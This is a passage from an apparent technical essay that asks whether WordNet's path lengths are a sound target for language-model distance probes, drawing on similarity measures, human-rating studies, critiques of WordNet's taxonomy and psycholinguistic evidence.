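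People may more naturally call a dog an animal than a mammal, but counting links to "animal" instead doesn't remove the unevenness. "Dog" is 2 links from "animal", the same as "chair" from "furniture", only because of a shortcut through "domestic animal". "Cat" has no such shortcut and is 7 links from "animal", though it is hard to see how a cat could be that much further from being an animal than a dog is.

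*Webly Supervised Semantic Embeddings for Large Scale Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) describes a more extreme case, "greyhound". One path goes through "hound", "hunting dog" and "dog" before reaching "animal" further up. The other goes from "greyhound" to "racer" to "animal". By the shortest route, "greyhound" is 2 links from "animal" but 3 from "dog". The researchers kept the longest path to the root because they found it gave more meaningful chains. Under their rule, "greyhound" is 10 links from "animal" instead of 2.

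Shortcuts like these also change the distances between pairs of words that have nothing to do with them. The paths from "dog" and "cat" both meet the path from "chair" at "whole", but "dog" is 11 links from "chair" and "cat" is 16. A model that placed both animals equally far from "chair" would not match WordNet's distance for at least one of them.

### What uneven links do to a probe's score

Suppose a language model represents the steps from "dog" to "mammal" and from "chair" to "furniture" as equally large. The target requires a squared distance of 4 between "dog" and "mammal" but 2 between "chair" and "furniture". The probe's matrix B can correct for this difference if the model distinguishes animals and furniture along different directions, but not if the model uses the same directions for both or if the mismatch occurs within a domain, as with "cat" and "dog".

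Differences between whole domains can therefore raise or lower a probe's score. The example below uses three pairs of furniture words and three pairs of animal words, with invented distances for two probes. Probe A's distances reflect only which domain a pair belongs to. Probe B orders the pairs within each domain correctly but scales distances in the two domains differently from WordNet.

| Pair | Path length in WordNet | Probe A | Probe B |
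|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Furniture 2 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Furniture 3 | 4 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Animals 1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Animals 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Animals 3 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation with path length is 0.88 for probe A and 0.20 for probe B. Probe A captures only that animal pairs in this set are further apart than furniture pairs, which is enough for a high score. Probe B orders the pairs correctly within both domains but still scores low. The example is extreme, but it shows why a single correlation over a mixed vocabulary is hard to interpret. The depth scores for nouns and verbs taken together have the same problem.

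### Four ways to correct the link count

People who use WordNet to score similarity have long tried to correct for uneven links, and four measures recur in this work. In the formulas below, a and b are the two synsets being compared, and c is their lowest common ancestor.

Leacock and Chodorow's measure is the one behind NLTK's score of 2.028 for "dog" and "cat":

similarity = −ln(p / 2D)

As before, p is the number of synsets on the path. The maximum depth D is the same for every pair, so the formula only rescales path length. It never changes the order of two pairs, and it still treats all links as equal.

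Wu and Palmer's measure takes depth into account:

similarity = 2 · depth(c) / (len(a, c) + len(b, c) + 2 · depth(c))

where len counts the links between two synsets. For the same number of links, a deeper common ancestor brings the score closer to 1. The measure assumes that links near the bottom of the hierarchy cover less meaning than links near the top. Wang and Hirst trace the intuition to an example by Richardson and Smeaton, who thought that "plant" and "animal" are further apart than "wolfhound" and "foxhound", although each pair has a shared parent.

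Some versions replace the denominator with depth(a) + depth(b), which equals the original denominator in a true tree but not in WordNet. If someone records the depth of "dog" as 8, this version gives "dog" and "cat" a similarity of 22/21, above the maximum of 1.

Resnik's own measure drops the link count altogether:

similarity = IC(c) = −log P(c)

IC stands for information content. P(c) is the probability that a noun in a corpus refers to c or to anything below it. Every occurrence of "dog" therefore also counts towards "canine", "mammal" and "entity". "Entity" covers all nouns, so its probability is 1 and its information content is 0. On this measure, two synsets are similar if their lowest (most specific) common ancestor is rare. Yang and Yin point out that all pairs with the same lowest common ancestor therefore get the same score, however far below it they are.

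Jiang and Conrath brought the path back by giving every link its own length. The link between a child and its parent has the length

IC(child) − IC(parent) = log( P(parent) / P(child) )

If most mentions of the parent are mentions of this child, the link is short. If the child is a rare special case, the link is long. When the lengths along the path from a up to c are added, every synset in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. The same happens between b and c, which leaves

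distance = IC(a) + IC(b) − 2 · IC(c)

Jiang and Conrath's full measure multiplies each link by factors for depth and density, but many later comparisons, including Yang and Yin's, use a simpler form without these factors.

Information content depends on the corpus, so the comparison below uses invented round probabilities and base-2 logarithms. The probabilities are 1/8 for "organism", 1/256 each for "plant" and "animal", 1/1,024 each for "mammal" and "furniture", 1/2,048 for "carnivore", 1/4,096 each for "dog" and "chair", and 1/8,192 for "cat". The value for "carnivore" is fairly realistic. NLTK's documentation gives "dog" and "cat" a Resnik score of about 7.91 using Brown Corpus counts and natural logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of about 1/2,700.

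| Pair | Links | Leacock–Chodorow | Wu–Palmer | Resnik | Jiang–Conrath distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair, furniture | 2 | 2.54 | 0.88 | 10 | 2 |
| plant, animal | 2 | 2.54 | 0.83 | 3 | 10 |
| dog, cat | 4 | 2.03 | 0.85 | 11 | 3 |
| dog, mammal | 4 | 2.03 | 0.82 | 10 | 2 |

By link count, "plant" and "animal" are closer than "dog" and "cat", which few people would accept. Leacock and Chodorow's measure gives the same order, and the other three reverse it. Wu and Palmer's measure reverses it only narrowly, though, and still ranks "dog" and "mammal" as the least similar pair, below "plant" and "animal".

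Resnik's measure and Jiang and Conrath's distance each give the same value to "dog" and "mammal" as to "chair" and "furniture", because the invented probabilities are the same for "dog" and "chair" and for "mammal" and "furniture". Whatever the probabilities, the synsets in between no longer affect the result. If the lexicographers had left out "canine" and "placental", the path from "dog" to "mammal" would have lost two links, but Jiang and Conrath's distance would have stayed at 2. Adding levels to a branch divides its length among more links without making it longer. This is the most direct answer to Resnik's objection, but it assumes that differences in frequency measure differences in meaning. A word can become more common because a newspaper writes more often about the thing it names, with no change in the word's meaning.

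Another version of information content does without a corpus. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A density compensation-based path computing model for measuring semantic similarity*, give its formula as

IC(c) = 1 − log(h + 1) / log(82,115)

where h is the number of synsets below c and 82,115 is the size of the noun hierarchy. A synset with no hyponyms gets 1, "entity" gets 0, and a synset with 286 hyponyms gets about 0.5. This is convenient, but it relies on the editors' own branching to correct for the editors' branching. If they added two hundred more dog breeds, "dog" would become a more general concept by this formula, even though nobody's idea of a dog had changed.

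The geometry of a distance probe suits these weighted lengths as well as it suits plain link counts, so researchers could train the same kind of probe on either. The exact construction for a tree gave each link a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. If a link has length w instead, giving it a vector of length √w makes the squared distance between two synsets equal the sum of the lengths on the path between them. With Jiang and Conrath's lengths, the squared distance is their measure, and the dot product of two synsets' vectors is Resnik's measure, because only the links shared by both paths from the root contribute to it.

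### Do depth and density track human judgments?

Wang and Hirst noticed that nobody had directly tested whether a similarity measure that allows for depth and density is better than one that ignores them. They took word pairs whose similarity people had rated and checked whether the depth and density of each pair's lowest common ancestor correlated with the ratings. Their main data combined a set of 65 pairs rated by 51 people with a set of 353 pairs, and they rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1.

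Depth helped predict similarity only in the deeper part of the hierarchy. Its Spearman correlation with similarity was 0.38 for common ancestors at depth 5 or more. For shallower ancestors it was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The researchers drew 100 pairs from each range and averaged over 100 draws, so the difference does not come from having more data in one range.

They found a plausible reason in the distribution of depths, which is roughly normal with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. Few synsets are near the top, so whether a synset is at depth 2 or depth 4 is little indication of how specific it is. Even in the deeper range, pairs with a deep common ancestor tend to be similar, but similar pairs need not have one. People rated the similarity of "coast" and "shore" at about 9 out of 10, although their common ancestor, "shore", is only 4 links below "entity".

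Some mismatches have little to do with link length. People gave "software" and "computer" a rating of 8.5, but their only common ancestor in WordNet is "entity". Wang and Hirst suggest that the raters confused relatedness with similarity. "Stock" and "jaguar" got 0.92, probably because the raters were thinking of company shares. In the sense of livestock, "stock" has the ancestor "placental" in common with "jaguar". Errors like these lower the correlation of every measure based on WordNet, corrected or not.

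Density did worse. After excluding extreme values above 100, Wang and Hirst found no correlation between density and similarity in the combined data. In the three separate sets, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.27 and was significant in only one, and barely so. Density varies little because more than 90% of synsets have one of a few small values, and the rare large values aren't informative. For example, "person" has an extreme density and is the common ancestor both of "man" and "woman" and of "boy" and "sage".

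Researchers disagree on the direction of the density correction. Jiang and Conrath's full formula makes links shorter in crowded parts of the hierarchy, on the theory that close neighbours differ only in details. An earlier formula by Michael Sussna makes those links longer, as Wang and Hirst point out. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Sussna's weights, in which a link is 1 unit long if the synsets at both ends have a single neighbour and approaches 2 units as the number of neighbours grows. They applied the weights to six similarity measures and two sets of rated pairs, one of 30 and one of 65. Eleven of the twelve correlations rose and one was practically unchanged, but the gains were small. Wu and Palmer's measure improved most, from 0.75 to 0.78 on the smaller set and from 0.79 to 0.82 on the larger.

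Zhu and colleagues then proposed their own density correction and reported that it raised the average correlation on the 30 pairs from below 0.80 to above 0.85. The formula has an adjustable parameter, and with only 30 pairs, a small adjustment could noticeably change the correlation, so the result needs confirmation on more words.

Wang and Hirst tried to repair both notions. They redefine a synset's depth as the share of all synsets that are no deeper than it. With a mean depth of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, going from depth 2 to 3 adds about 0.005 to this share, while going from 8 to 9 adds about 0.19. The second parent of "dog" is a problem here too, because "dog" is about as specific as the median noun at depth 8 but more specific than 99% of nouns at depth 13.

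Their new density adds a synset's own density to that of its parents, averaged if there are several, and so on up to the root. Its correlation with similarity was about three times that of the old density, reaching 0.73 on the 30-pair set. But a total that adds something at every level will usually grow with depth, and depth alone had reached 0.71 on the same pairs. The new density may therefore correlate with similarity mostly because it is another measure of depth.

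The two repairs made little difference within complete similarity measures. The best version of Wu and Palmer's measure rose from 0.78 to 0.79 on the 65 pairs, and the best version of Jiang and Conrath's rose from 0.81 to 0.82. The average improvements were statistically significant, but they do not suggest that depth and density were limiting these measures much.

### Plain path length does surprisingly well

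Yang and Yin compared eight WordNet measures with human ratings on seven sets of word pairs (three of nouns, three of verbs and one mixed). When words had several senses, they used the sense of each word that gave the highest similarity. The largest noun set has 666 pairs from SimLex-999, whose designers asked people to rate similarity rather than association.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with ratings of 666 noun pairs |
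|---|---|
| Path length | 0.58 |
| Leacock–Chodorow | 0.58 |
| Wu–Palmer | 0.57 |
| Jiang–Conrath | 0.57 |
| Resnik | 0.51 |

Across all seven sets, Yang and Yin found no significant difference between measures that count links and measures that use information content. They concluded that path length is the main factor in predicting similarity, and that weighting the links plays a minor role at most.

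This is evidence against a strong version of Resnik's objection, that uneven links make path length meaningless. If they did, path length could not reach 0.58 on hundreds of noun pairs and match measures designed to correct it. Its performance also doesn't depend much on how common the words are, since it scored 0.61 on the rarest third of the frequency ranges and 0.57 on the other two.

The result is less decisive about whether a link means the same everywhere, because path length, Leacock–Chodorow and Wu–Palmer correlate at 0.98 with one another on these 666 pairs. They rank the pairs in almost the same order, so human ratings can hardly show which measure is better. Testing the objection would require pairs on which the measures differ, such as "plant" and "animal" compared with "dog" and "cat". It would also require many pairs from both deep and shallow domains. Yang and Yin break their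 results down by frequency, number of senses and degree of similarity, but not by domain.

A score of 0.58 is also well below the correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 between the average ratings that separate groups of people give the same nouns. Path length scores even lower within narrower ranges of similarity, with 0.49 for the least similar pairs, 0.26 for those in the middle and 0.34 for the most similar. About two thirds of the most similar noun pairs are 0, 1 or 2 links apart, so path length has few values for ranking them. It is good at telling near synonyms from unrelated words but much weaker at finer comparisons.

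Yang and Yin also report contrary evidence. In 1998 McHale applied the same measures to 28 noun pairs in WordNet and in Roget's Thesaurus, which generally has no more than eight levels. Path length correlated with human ratings at 0.67 in WordNet and 0.89 in Roget's. In WordNet, Resnik's measure reached 0.79 and Jiang and Conrath's 0.83, so here the corrections did help in the less regular of the two hierarchies, as we would expect if Resnik's objection is right. But 28 pairs are very few, and Roget's links words by association as well as by kind. In a later comparison by Jarmasz and Szpakowicz, path length again did better in Roget's on 30 pairs (0.87 against 0.76), but on 65 pairs the two were practically equal, at 0.81 and 0.80.

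### From similarity ratings to probes

Differences in link count affect a distance probe more than they affect a similarity measure tested against people's ratings of everyday word pairs. People rate two unrelated words near zero whether WordNet puts them 11 or 16 links apart, so the five-link difference between "dog"–"chair" and "cat"–"chair" barely affects the similarity measure's score. A distance probe trained on absolute error has to account for all five links. Most pairs drawn at random from the whole noun hierarchy are likely to be about this distant, and their link counts depend largely on how many levels the editors put between each word and the top.

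The rating studies also scored each word pair using the most favourable senses of the two words under each measure. A probe gets one target value per pair, which may be based on the wrong senses. Path length may therefore work well as a similarity score but poorly as a training target, especially for distances across domains.

Human ratings cannot show whether language models follow plain or weighted links. Yang and Yin compared similarity scores from several sets of word vectors with scores from WordNet. On the 666 noun pairs, the average correlation was 0.45, and for BERT it was 0.50. But they averaged over the WordNet measures, so these figures cannot show whether the vectors better match plain or weighted link lengths. They also obtained BERT's vectors by feeding it WordNet's definitions, which may have raised its correlation with WordNet.

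A more direct test would be to train one probe on path length and another on Jiang and Conrath's distance, using the same model and words, and compare their errors in each domain. If uneven links in WordNet are causing errors, the second probe should do better, especially on pairs such as "cat" and "animal", where many of the links come from scientific ranks. Word frequency would complicate the comparison, because it is part of the definition of Jiang and Conrath's distance and a language model's vectors probably encode it. The second probe could therefore do better by recovering frequency alone, so the test would need a control in which each word keeps its frequency but gets a random place in the hierarchy.

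## How sound are the distinctions that WordNet's editors drew?

A distance in WordNet could be wrong even if every link had the right length, because the editors may have split a word into senses that readers cannot tell apart or put a synset under the wrong hypernym. Philosophers, annotators and WordNet's own builders have found quite a few of these faults.

### How finely WordNet splits words

Users of Open English Wordnet often complain that two synsets seem to mean the same thing. The editors therefore wrote rules for telling senses apart, which *English WordNet 2020* (McCrae, Rademaker and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with "rock". Two of the word's senses had unclear definitions, but their places in the hierarchy showed that one is a countable physical object and the other an uncountable material.

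In WordNet 3.0, "rock" as an object is a kind of natural object, and the chain continues through "whole" and "object" to "physical entity". "Rock" as a material reaches "physical entity" through "material", "substance" and "matter". The choice of sense changes the target distance for every pair that includes "rock".

| Other word | Links from "rock", the object | Links from "rock", the material |
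|---|---|---|
| boulder | 1 | 9 |
| granite | 10 | 2 |
| coast | 6 | 8 |
| cat | 12 | 16 |

WordNet separates "rock" the object from "rock" the material and places them 8 links apart, twice the distance between "dog" and "cat". But in "they climbed over bare rock", a reader could defend either sense. Researchers who always take the first synset listed get the object, even in a textbook passage about how granite forms.

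Trained annotators disagree about WordNet's senses fairly often. In Senseval-2, a 2001 competition for programs that label word senses, two annotators chose the same sense of a verb about 71% of the time. When Martha Palmer and colleagues merged closely related senses into groups, agreement rose to about 82%. For OntoNotes (2006), a large annotated collection of texts, Eduard Hovy and colleagues tested each word's coarser senses on a sample of sentences and revised them if agreement was below 90%. Merging senses raises agreement partly because annotators with fewer options have fewer ways to disagree. Verbs are also usually harder to label than nouns, so disagreement is probably less of a problem for a probe trained on nouns.

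Using coarser senses doesn't easily fix the problem for a distance probe, because a merged sense still needs a place in the hierarchy. If someone merged the two senses of "rock" and kept both parents, "boulder" and "granite" would be 3 links apart instead of 11. That may well be closer to what people think, but a decision about the senses of one word can then change the distance between two others.

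### Kinds and roles

The best-known critique of WordNet's is-a links comes from OntoClean, Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty's method for checking hierarchies using distinctions from philosophy. Gangemi, Guarino and Oltramari applied its principles to WordNet's top levels in *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* (2001).

One of these distinctions is between kinds, such as "person", and roles, such as "student". Anything that is a person must be one for as long as it exists, but every student could stop being a student and still exist. In OntoClean, kinds are rigid and roles are anti-rigid, and a kind cannot go below a role.

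Suppose that "student" were a hypernym of "person", so that being a person required being a student. Every person is necessarily a person, and would therefore necessarily be a student. But no student is necessarily a student, so the link leads to a contradiction. The opposite link, from "student" up to "person", causes no such contradiction.

Near the top of its hierarchy, WordNet gives "person" two hypernyms, "organism" and "causal agent". Gangemi and colleagues would keep the first link but drop the second, because they regard causing something as a role, and under their rule a kind such as "person" cannot have a role as a hypernym. The ability to act may be essential to people, but they reply that WordNet also lists germicides and antifungal drugs under "causal agent", and these substances are not essentially causes of anything.

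Removing the disputed link between "person" and "causal agent" would change the target for a probe. In WordNet 3.0, "person" is 3 links below "entity" through "causal agent" but 6 through "organism". Removing the link would also increase the distance between "person" and "rock", in the sense of material, from 6 links to 9.

The distinction between kinds and roles also applies to "canine" and "domestic animal", the two parents of "dog". Among the hyponyms of "animal", the critics found kinds such as "chordate" alongside roles such as "prey", "captive" and "domestic animal". If "domestic animal" is a role, "dog" does not belong under it, since a dog that runs wild is still a dog. Removing this link would leave only the route through "canine", putting "dog" 7 links from "animal", the same distance as "cat". But domestication may be part of what dogs are as a species, even if a particular dog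 runs wild. Whether the link should stay depends on what "domestic" means, which we can't determine by counting links.

It is also debatable whether a dictionary has to follow OntoClean. WordNet's original test was whether speakers accept "An x is a (kind of) y", and most would surely accept that a dog is a domestic animal, so the link passes. It becomes a problem when researchers treat it as the same kind of link as the one from "dog" to "canine".

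The critique also has limits as evidence. It covered only the upper levels of WordNet 1.6, and it gives clear examples but no estimate of what share of all noun links breaks the rule.

### Classes and individuals

Early versions of WordNet used the same link for "a songwriter is a composer", which puts one class inside another, and "Beethoven is a composer", which puts an individual in a class. Gangemi and colleagues objected to this and suggested a separate "instance of" relation.

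According to Miller and Hristea's *WordNet Nouns*, WordNet's builders had resisted distinguishing classes from instances because they meant to describe vocabulary, not to build an ontology (a formal inventory of the kinds of things that exist). But users increasingly treated the noun hierarchy as an ontology. Miller and Hristea illustrate the distinction with the word "numerous". "Women are numerous" makes sense because "woman" names a class, but "Rosa Parks is numerous" does not, because "Rosa Parks" names an individual.

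WordNet's editors could not find the instances automatically. An instance should have a capital letter and no hyponyms, but many words that fit this description name classes. Tylenol, for example, is capitalized, but it names a class because people can take two Tylenol. So Miller and Hristea each labelled the same 24,073 synsets by hand as classes or instances. *Towards Building a WordNet Noun Ontology* (Miller and Hristea, 2006) gives the counts.

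| | Hristea: class | Hristea: instance |
|---|---|---|
| Miller: class | 14,167 | 2,673 |
| Miller: instance | 98 | 7,135 |

They agreed on 21,302 synsets, or 88%. Two people with these proportions of labels would agree on about 54% by chance, so the usual correction gives

kappa = (0.885 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.75

where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is respectable, but the disagreements were almost all in one direction. In 2,673 of 2,771 cases, Hristea saw an instance where Miller saw a class. Miller used the instance label only when he knew of a unique referent, while Hristea weighed the evidence for both labels. On units of measurement, currencies and numbers, their agreement was no better than chance.

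Some cases were difficult in principle. Hristea considered Sardinian and Tuscan instances of Italian, but Miller considered every language a class, and his view prevailed. They agreed that the Mahabharata is an instance of a sacred text but argued about the Bible, because WordNet lists hyponyms for it, such as the Vulgate and the King James version. They eventually made the Bible a class. Miller and Hristea suspect that it was given this extra level because WordNet's compilers knew more about the Bible than about other sacred texts.

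Miller and Hristea settled on 7,671 instances, which WordNet has marked since version 2.1. This number is much closer to Miller's initial count of 7,233 than to Hristea's 9,808. Researchers who want only classes have to exclude the instances explicitly, because NLTK's depth and path functions follow both instance links and subclass links. If they don't, "Beethoven" and "songwriter" are 2 links apart, like two breeds of dog, even though Beethoven is a person and songwriter is an occupation.

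### What later editors corrected

McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond write that perhaps the biggest criticisms of Princeton WordNet are that it contains errors and that some of its senses are too fine or too coarse. They started the project that became Open English Wordnet partly because the database had these problems and was no longer being updated.

The 2020 edition contained over 15,000 changes, but most came from adding material from other wordnets. The edition gained about 2,260 synsets and 5,600 links between synsets. The editors closed just 161 requests from users for corrections, including 32 about duplicate synsets, 18 about wrong relations and 5 about missing relations. Only one request was to split a synset in two, so users seem to find WordNet's senses too fine much more often than too coarse.

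Nobody had systematically checked the more than 285,000 links in the previous edition, and volunteers report errors when they happen to notice them. The eighteen wrong relations therefore don't give an error rate.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of english-wordnet*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists later corrections. For the 2023 edition, the editors moved all roles under "actor" and made "actor" a kind of causal agent, which at least partly addresses the distinction between kinds and roles. They also merged "social gathering" with "social occasion". For 2024, they merged senses of "individual", removed a link from "boss" to "man" and ensured that no instance has hyponyms. In 2025, they moved proper nouns to a separate resource, Open English Namenet. Open English Wordnet's *Issues* page shows that users were still reporting wrong links, including one that made "creature" a kind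 of person.

The release notes do not include a count of the target distances that these corrections changed. Correcting a single link high in the hierarchy can change the distances between thousands of pairs, while merging two rare senses may change none in a test set. Researchers who use NLTK's standard WordNet data, which is still version 3.0, get none of these corrections.

### Scientific and abstract levels

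Some of WordNet's distinctions are correct but require expert knowledge. The hierarchy has six levels between "cat" and "animal", including "placental" and "chordate". Every cat is both, but many native speakers have never used either word and could hardly say whether a cat is a kind of chordate, so the editors must have relied more on zoology than on ordinary usage here.

Without these two levels, "cat" would be 5 links from "animal" instead of 7, and 14 from "chair" instead of 16. The distance between "cat" and "dog" would remain 4, because the path between them goes only as high as "carnivore", which is below both levels. The scientific levels therefore matter most when comparing distant groups of animals with each other, or animals with everything else.

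Expert classification can also leave out a link that ordinary speakers would expect. In version 3.0, "rose" is a kind of shrub. The shortest path from "rose" to "flower" has 6 links, going up through "shrub" and "woody plant" to "vascular plant" and then down through two more botanical groups. This path is longer than the one from "dog" to "cat". Open English Wordnet added a direct link from "rose" to "flower" in its 2024 edition.

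A language model might know zoology and botany well, since its training data usually includes encyclopedias and textbooks. WordNet's scientific levels are therefore a fair test of whether a model has learned biological classification, but it is less clear that they test whether it organises concepts as ordinary speakers do.

The top of the hierarchy has the opposite problem, because the editors had no science of "whole" and "abstraction" to follow. In 1993, Miller and his colleagues doubted that people would agree on words for such concepts. Version 1.6 still had nine separate hierarchies, and the builders added the single root "entity" only in version 2.1, when they gave in to requests for something more like an ontology. Version 1.6 had no path between "joy" and "cat", because feelings and animals were in separate hierarchies, but in version 3.0 the two words are 19 links apart, on a path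 through "entity".

The editors also reclassified some concepts. "Feeling" was under "psychological feature" in version 1.6 but is under "state" in version 3.0. Gangemi and colleagues also found the synset "abstraction" confused. WordNet listed "attribute", "relation", "time" and "space" under it, but its definition, a general concept formed from specific examples, suits only the first two. A probe trained on pairs from the whole noun hierarchy has to reproduce many distances that depend on these choices.

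### What speaks for WordNet

Critics can find these faults partly because WordNet's claims are so explicit. Each synset has a definition, and each link joins one sense to another. Jarmasz (2003) points out in *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* that readers of Roget's, by contrast, have to infer how the words in a group are related. A program can count steps in Roget's too, but a step there does not mean that one thing is a kind of another.

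People have also checked a great deal of WordNet by hand. Miller and Hristea read through more than 24,000 synsets to draw a single distinction. The editors of the 2020 edition considered adding synsets from a Polish project's extension of WordNet. They used software to reduce 7,656 candidates to 2,084, then reviewed those by hand and found 1,843 acceptable.

A new synset now needs at least 100 examples of the word in the proposed sense and a definition that gives the type of thing and what sets it apart. A new noun also needs a hypernym. McCrae and colleagues admit that these rules are much stricter than Princeton's and would remove many existing synsets, but the editors do not plan to apply them to the old entries.

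Coverage is another strong point. The Global Wordnet Association's *Other Languages* page calls Princeton's database the most complete and accurate wordnet. The association exists to promote wordnets, and the comparison is only with other wordnets, but few alternatives of any kind combine tens of thousands of noun senses with definitions and hand-made is-a links. Jarmasz, who was proposing a rival resource, still argued that computational linguists should build on lexicographers' decisions rather than try to do without them.

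### Which faults are noise and which are bias?

An isolated slip, such as a wrong hypernym for one rare word, acts much like random error. If such errors have nothing to do with the true distances or with the model, they lower the correlation by a predictable factor:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + E))

Random errors in WordNet's distances multiply a model's correlation by √(V/(V + E)), where V is the variance of the true distances and E is the variance of the errors. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 4 links and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the factor is √(16/20), or about 0.89. A model whose correlation with the true distances is 0.60 would then score 0.54. The formula is for Pearson's correlation, but Spearman's usually falls similarly. Such errors make a model look worse than it is, but they don't favour one kind of concept.

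Errors in assigning senses are only partly random. An annotator's occasional slips may cancel out over many sentences, but a rule that always picks the first sense repeats the same error every time the word occurs. Wrong senses also tend to make words seem farther apart than they are. Closely related words, such as "rock" and "granite", can end up far apart if one of them gets the wrong sense, but unrelated words rarely end up close together, because most senses of most words are far from one another. Wrong senses therefore distort the results most for close pairs, where a probe should find the clearest evidence of hierarchy.

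An extra link can shorten the shortest path between two concepts but never lengthen it, so if "person" does not belong under "causal agent", some distances from "person" are too small and none are too large. A missing link, such as the one between "rose" and "flower", has the opposite effect. Extra levels such as "placental" and "chordate" can only lengthen the paths that cross them. This mainly affects animals, though plants have similar botanical levels.

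More data will not remove this bias, because the same levels lengthen the same paths in every sample. The bias can also raise the score of a model that places animals very far from artifacts, even if the model has learned nothing about chordates.

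## Do people's judgments follow WordNet's path lengths?

WordNet's path lengths could still be a reasonable target for a probe if they agreed with people's judgments of the same words. They agree fairly well with ratings of how similar two things are, but poorly with how quickly people confirm an is-a sentence, how good an example of a category they consider something to be, or which hypernym they name.

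### How quickly people confirm "a dog is an animal"

In their 1969 experiments, Collins and Quillian also timed people as they read sentences about categories, such as "a canary is a bird", and pressed a button to say whether each was true. People took longer to judge "a canary is an animal", again as if they had to climb one more level.

Collins and Quillian counted one link from "canary" to "bird" and one more to "animal". In WordNet 3.0, "canary" is 4 links below "bird", through "finch", "oscine" and "passerine", and 7 links below "animal". Their experiment therefore supports WordNet's order for the three terms but not the number of links between them.

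In 1973, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found that people sometimes confirm a more distant category faster than a closer one. For example, people confirmed "a dog is an animal" faster than "a dog is a mammal". Association seems to predict these times better than distance in the hierarchy does. According to *Semantic effects in a mental comparison task*, people confirm a sentence faster the more closely they associate its two terms, whether association is measured by relatedness ratings or by how often people produce one word in response to the other.

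A tree cannot reproduce this reversal, whatever lengths its links have. If the path from "dog" to "animal" goes through "mammal", then

d(dog, animal) = d(dog, mammal) + d(mammal, animal)

and "animal" can only be closer than "mammal" if some link has a negative length. Jiang and Conrath's weighted links therefore don't help here. WordNet does get the order right for "dog", but only because of the shortcut through "domestic animal", which "cat" lacks. If people treat cats as they treat dogs, a model that followed their reaction times would match WordNet's order for one animal and not for the other.

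A simpler explanation for the reversal is that people may recognise "animal" faster than "mammal" because it is a much more common word. WordNet's builders similarly suggested that reaction times reflect how people use words. That defends the is-a links, since a slow answer is still a "yes", but not the use of link counts to measure how close two concepts are in people's minds.

### Good and poor examples of a category

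In the early 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch began asking people how well an item fitted their idea of a category. For instance, a robin is a good example of a bird and a penguin is a poor one. Rosch and Mervis report that people can rate typicality reliably and that the ratings predict how they perform in several other tasks.

Path length in WordNet does not measure typicality. If all links count equally, a bird's distance from "bird" depends only on the number of levels between them, and WordNet's editors added those levels for zoological reasons. In version 3.0, "robin" and "penguin" are both 4 links below "bird", while "ostrich" is only 2 links below it, so by link count an ostrich is a better example of a bird than a robin is. Links of different lengths could correct this, but someone would have to set the lengths from typicality ratings, which WordNet does not contain.

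In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) collected graded judgments on a much larger scale. More than 600 native English speakers used a slider to answer questions of the form "Is X a type of Y?" Each of the 2,616 word pairs got at least 10 ratings, which the researchers averaged and converted to a scale from 0 to 10. They deliberately didn't separate how typical X is of Y from doubts about whether X belongs to Y at all, because ordinary speakers would find the distinction hard to apply.

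The table below sets some of their ratings for "animal" beside the shortest link counts in WordNet 3.0.

| Word | Rating as a type of animal | Links to "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 10.0 | 7 |
| monkey | 10.0 | 6 |
| bat | 9.52 | 5 |
| snake | 8.75 | 5 |
| snail | 8.62 | 4 |
| mongoose | 8.33 | 7 |
| crab | 7.27 | 5 |

People's ratings of these seven animals as examples of "animal" don't follow the lengths of their WordNet paths to that word. "Cat" and "mongoose" are equally far from "animal", but people consider the cat a better example. The snail has the shortest path and one of the lower ratings. The three best examples (cat, monkey and bat) all have paths at least as long as those of the snake, the snail and the crab.

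Across the whole dataset, the average ratings for nouns rise with distance. Noun pairs one link apart received 7.99 on average, those two links apart 8.31, three links 8.39, and four or more 8.62. Vulić and colleagues suggest that a large difference in generality makes the answer more obvious. It is easier to be sure that an oven is an appliance than that a navigator is an explorer. They also point out that nouns high in the hierarchy often name broad but well-defined categories, such as "food" and "vehicle".

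The choice of pairs probably also contributed to the rise. Most came from a free-association experiment, in which people saw a word and wrote down the first word that came to mind. Vulić and colleagues dropped any pair that only one or two people had produced, a filter that can keep "cat" and "animal" but is very unlikely to keep "cat" and "chordate". The long paths in the dataset therefore mostly end at a familiar word, so the average of 8.62 doesn't apply to long paths in general.

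Verbs showed the opposite trend, falling from 7.49 at one link to 5.12 at four or more. The researchers attribute this to the abstract and ambiguous verbs near the top of the hierarchy, such as "get" and "set". A probe trained on both nouns and verbs would therefore have a target that rises with human judgments for one and falls for the other.

People agreed with WordNet much more about which nouns form is-a pairs, and which noun in each pair is the more general, than about path lengths. Nouns that share a direct hypernym were rated only 3.29 on average, and unrelated nouns 0.64. When the researchers reversed the hypernym pairs and asked, for example, whether a vehicle is a type of motorcycle, 94% of the pairs scored lower than in the original order. The share rose with distance, from 89% at one link to 96% at three. These results support WordNet's links, and they support using WordNet to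 test whether a probe can predict that one word is a hypernym of another more than to test whether it can predict how far apart they are.

Vulić and colleagues also correlated the ratings with three WordNet similarity measures over all 2,616 pairs. The Spearman correlation was 0.21 for both a shortest-path measure and Leacock and Chodorow's measure, and 0.23 for Wu and Palmer's. A baseline built mainly on how common the two words are did better than all three, at 0.28. An individual rater's scores correlated with the average of the other raters' scores at about 0.86.

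Much of the gap between 0.21 and 0.86 comes from the limits of path length. Path length is the same in both directions, so "motorcycle" and "vehicle" get the same score in either order, but people rated the pair 9.85 with "motorcycle" first and 1.09 with "vehicle" first. It also places two siblings, at 2 links, closer than a word and a distant hypernym, as Vulić and colleagues acknowledge. The averages for hypernym pairs alone are better evidence because they avoid both problems. For nouns, those averages still don't fall with distance.

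### The level at which people name things

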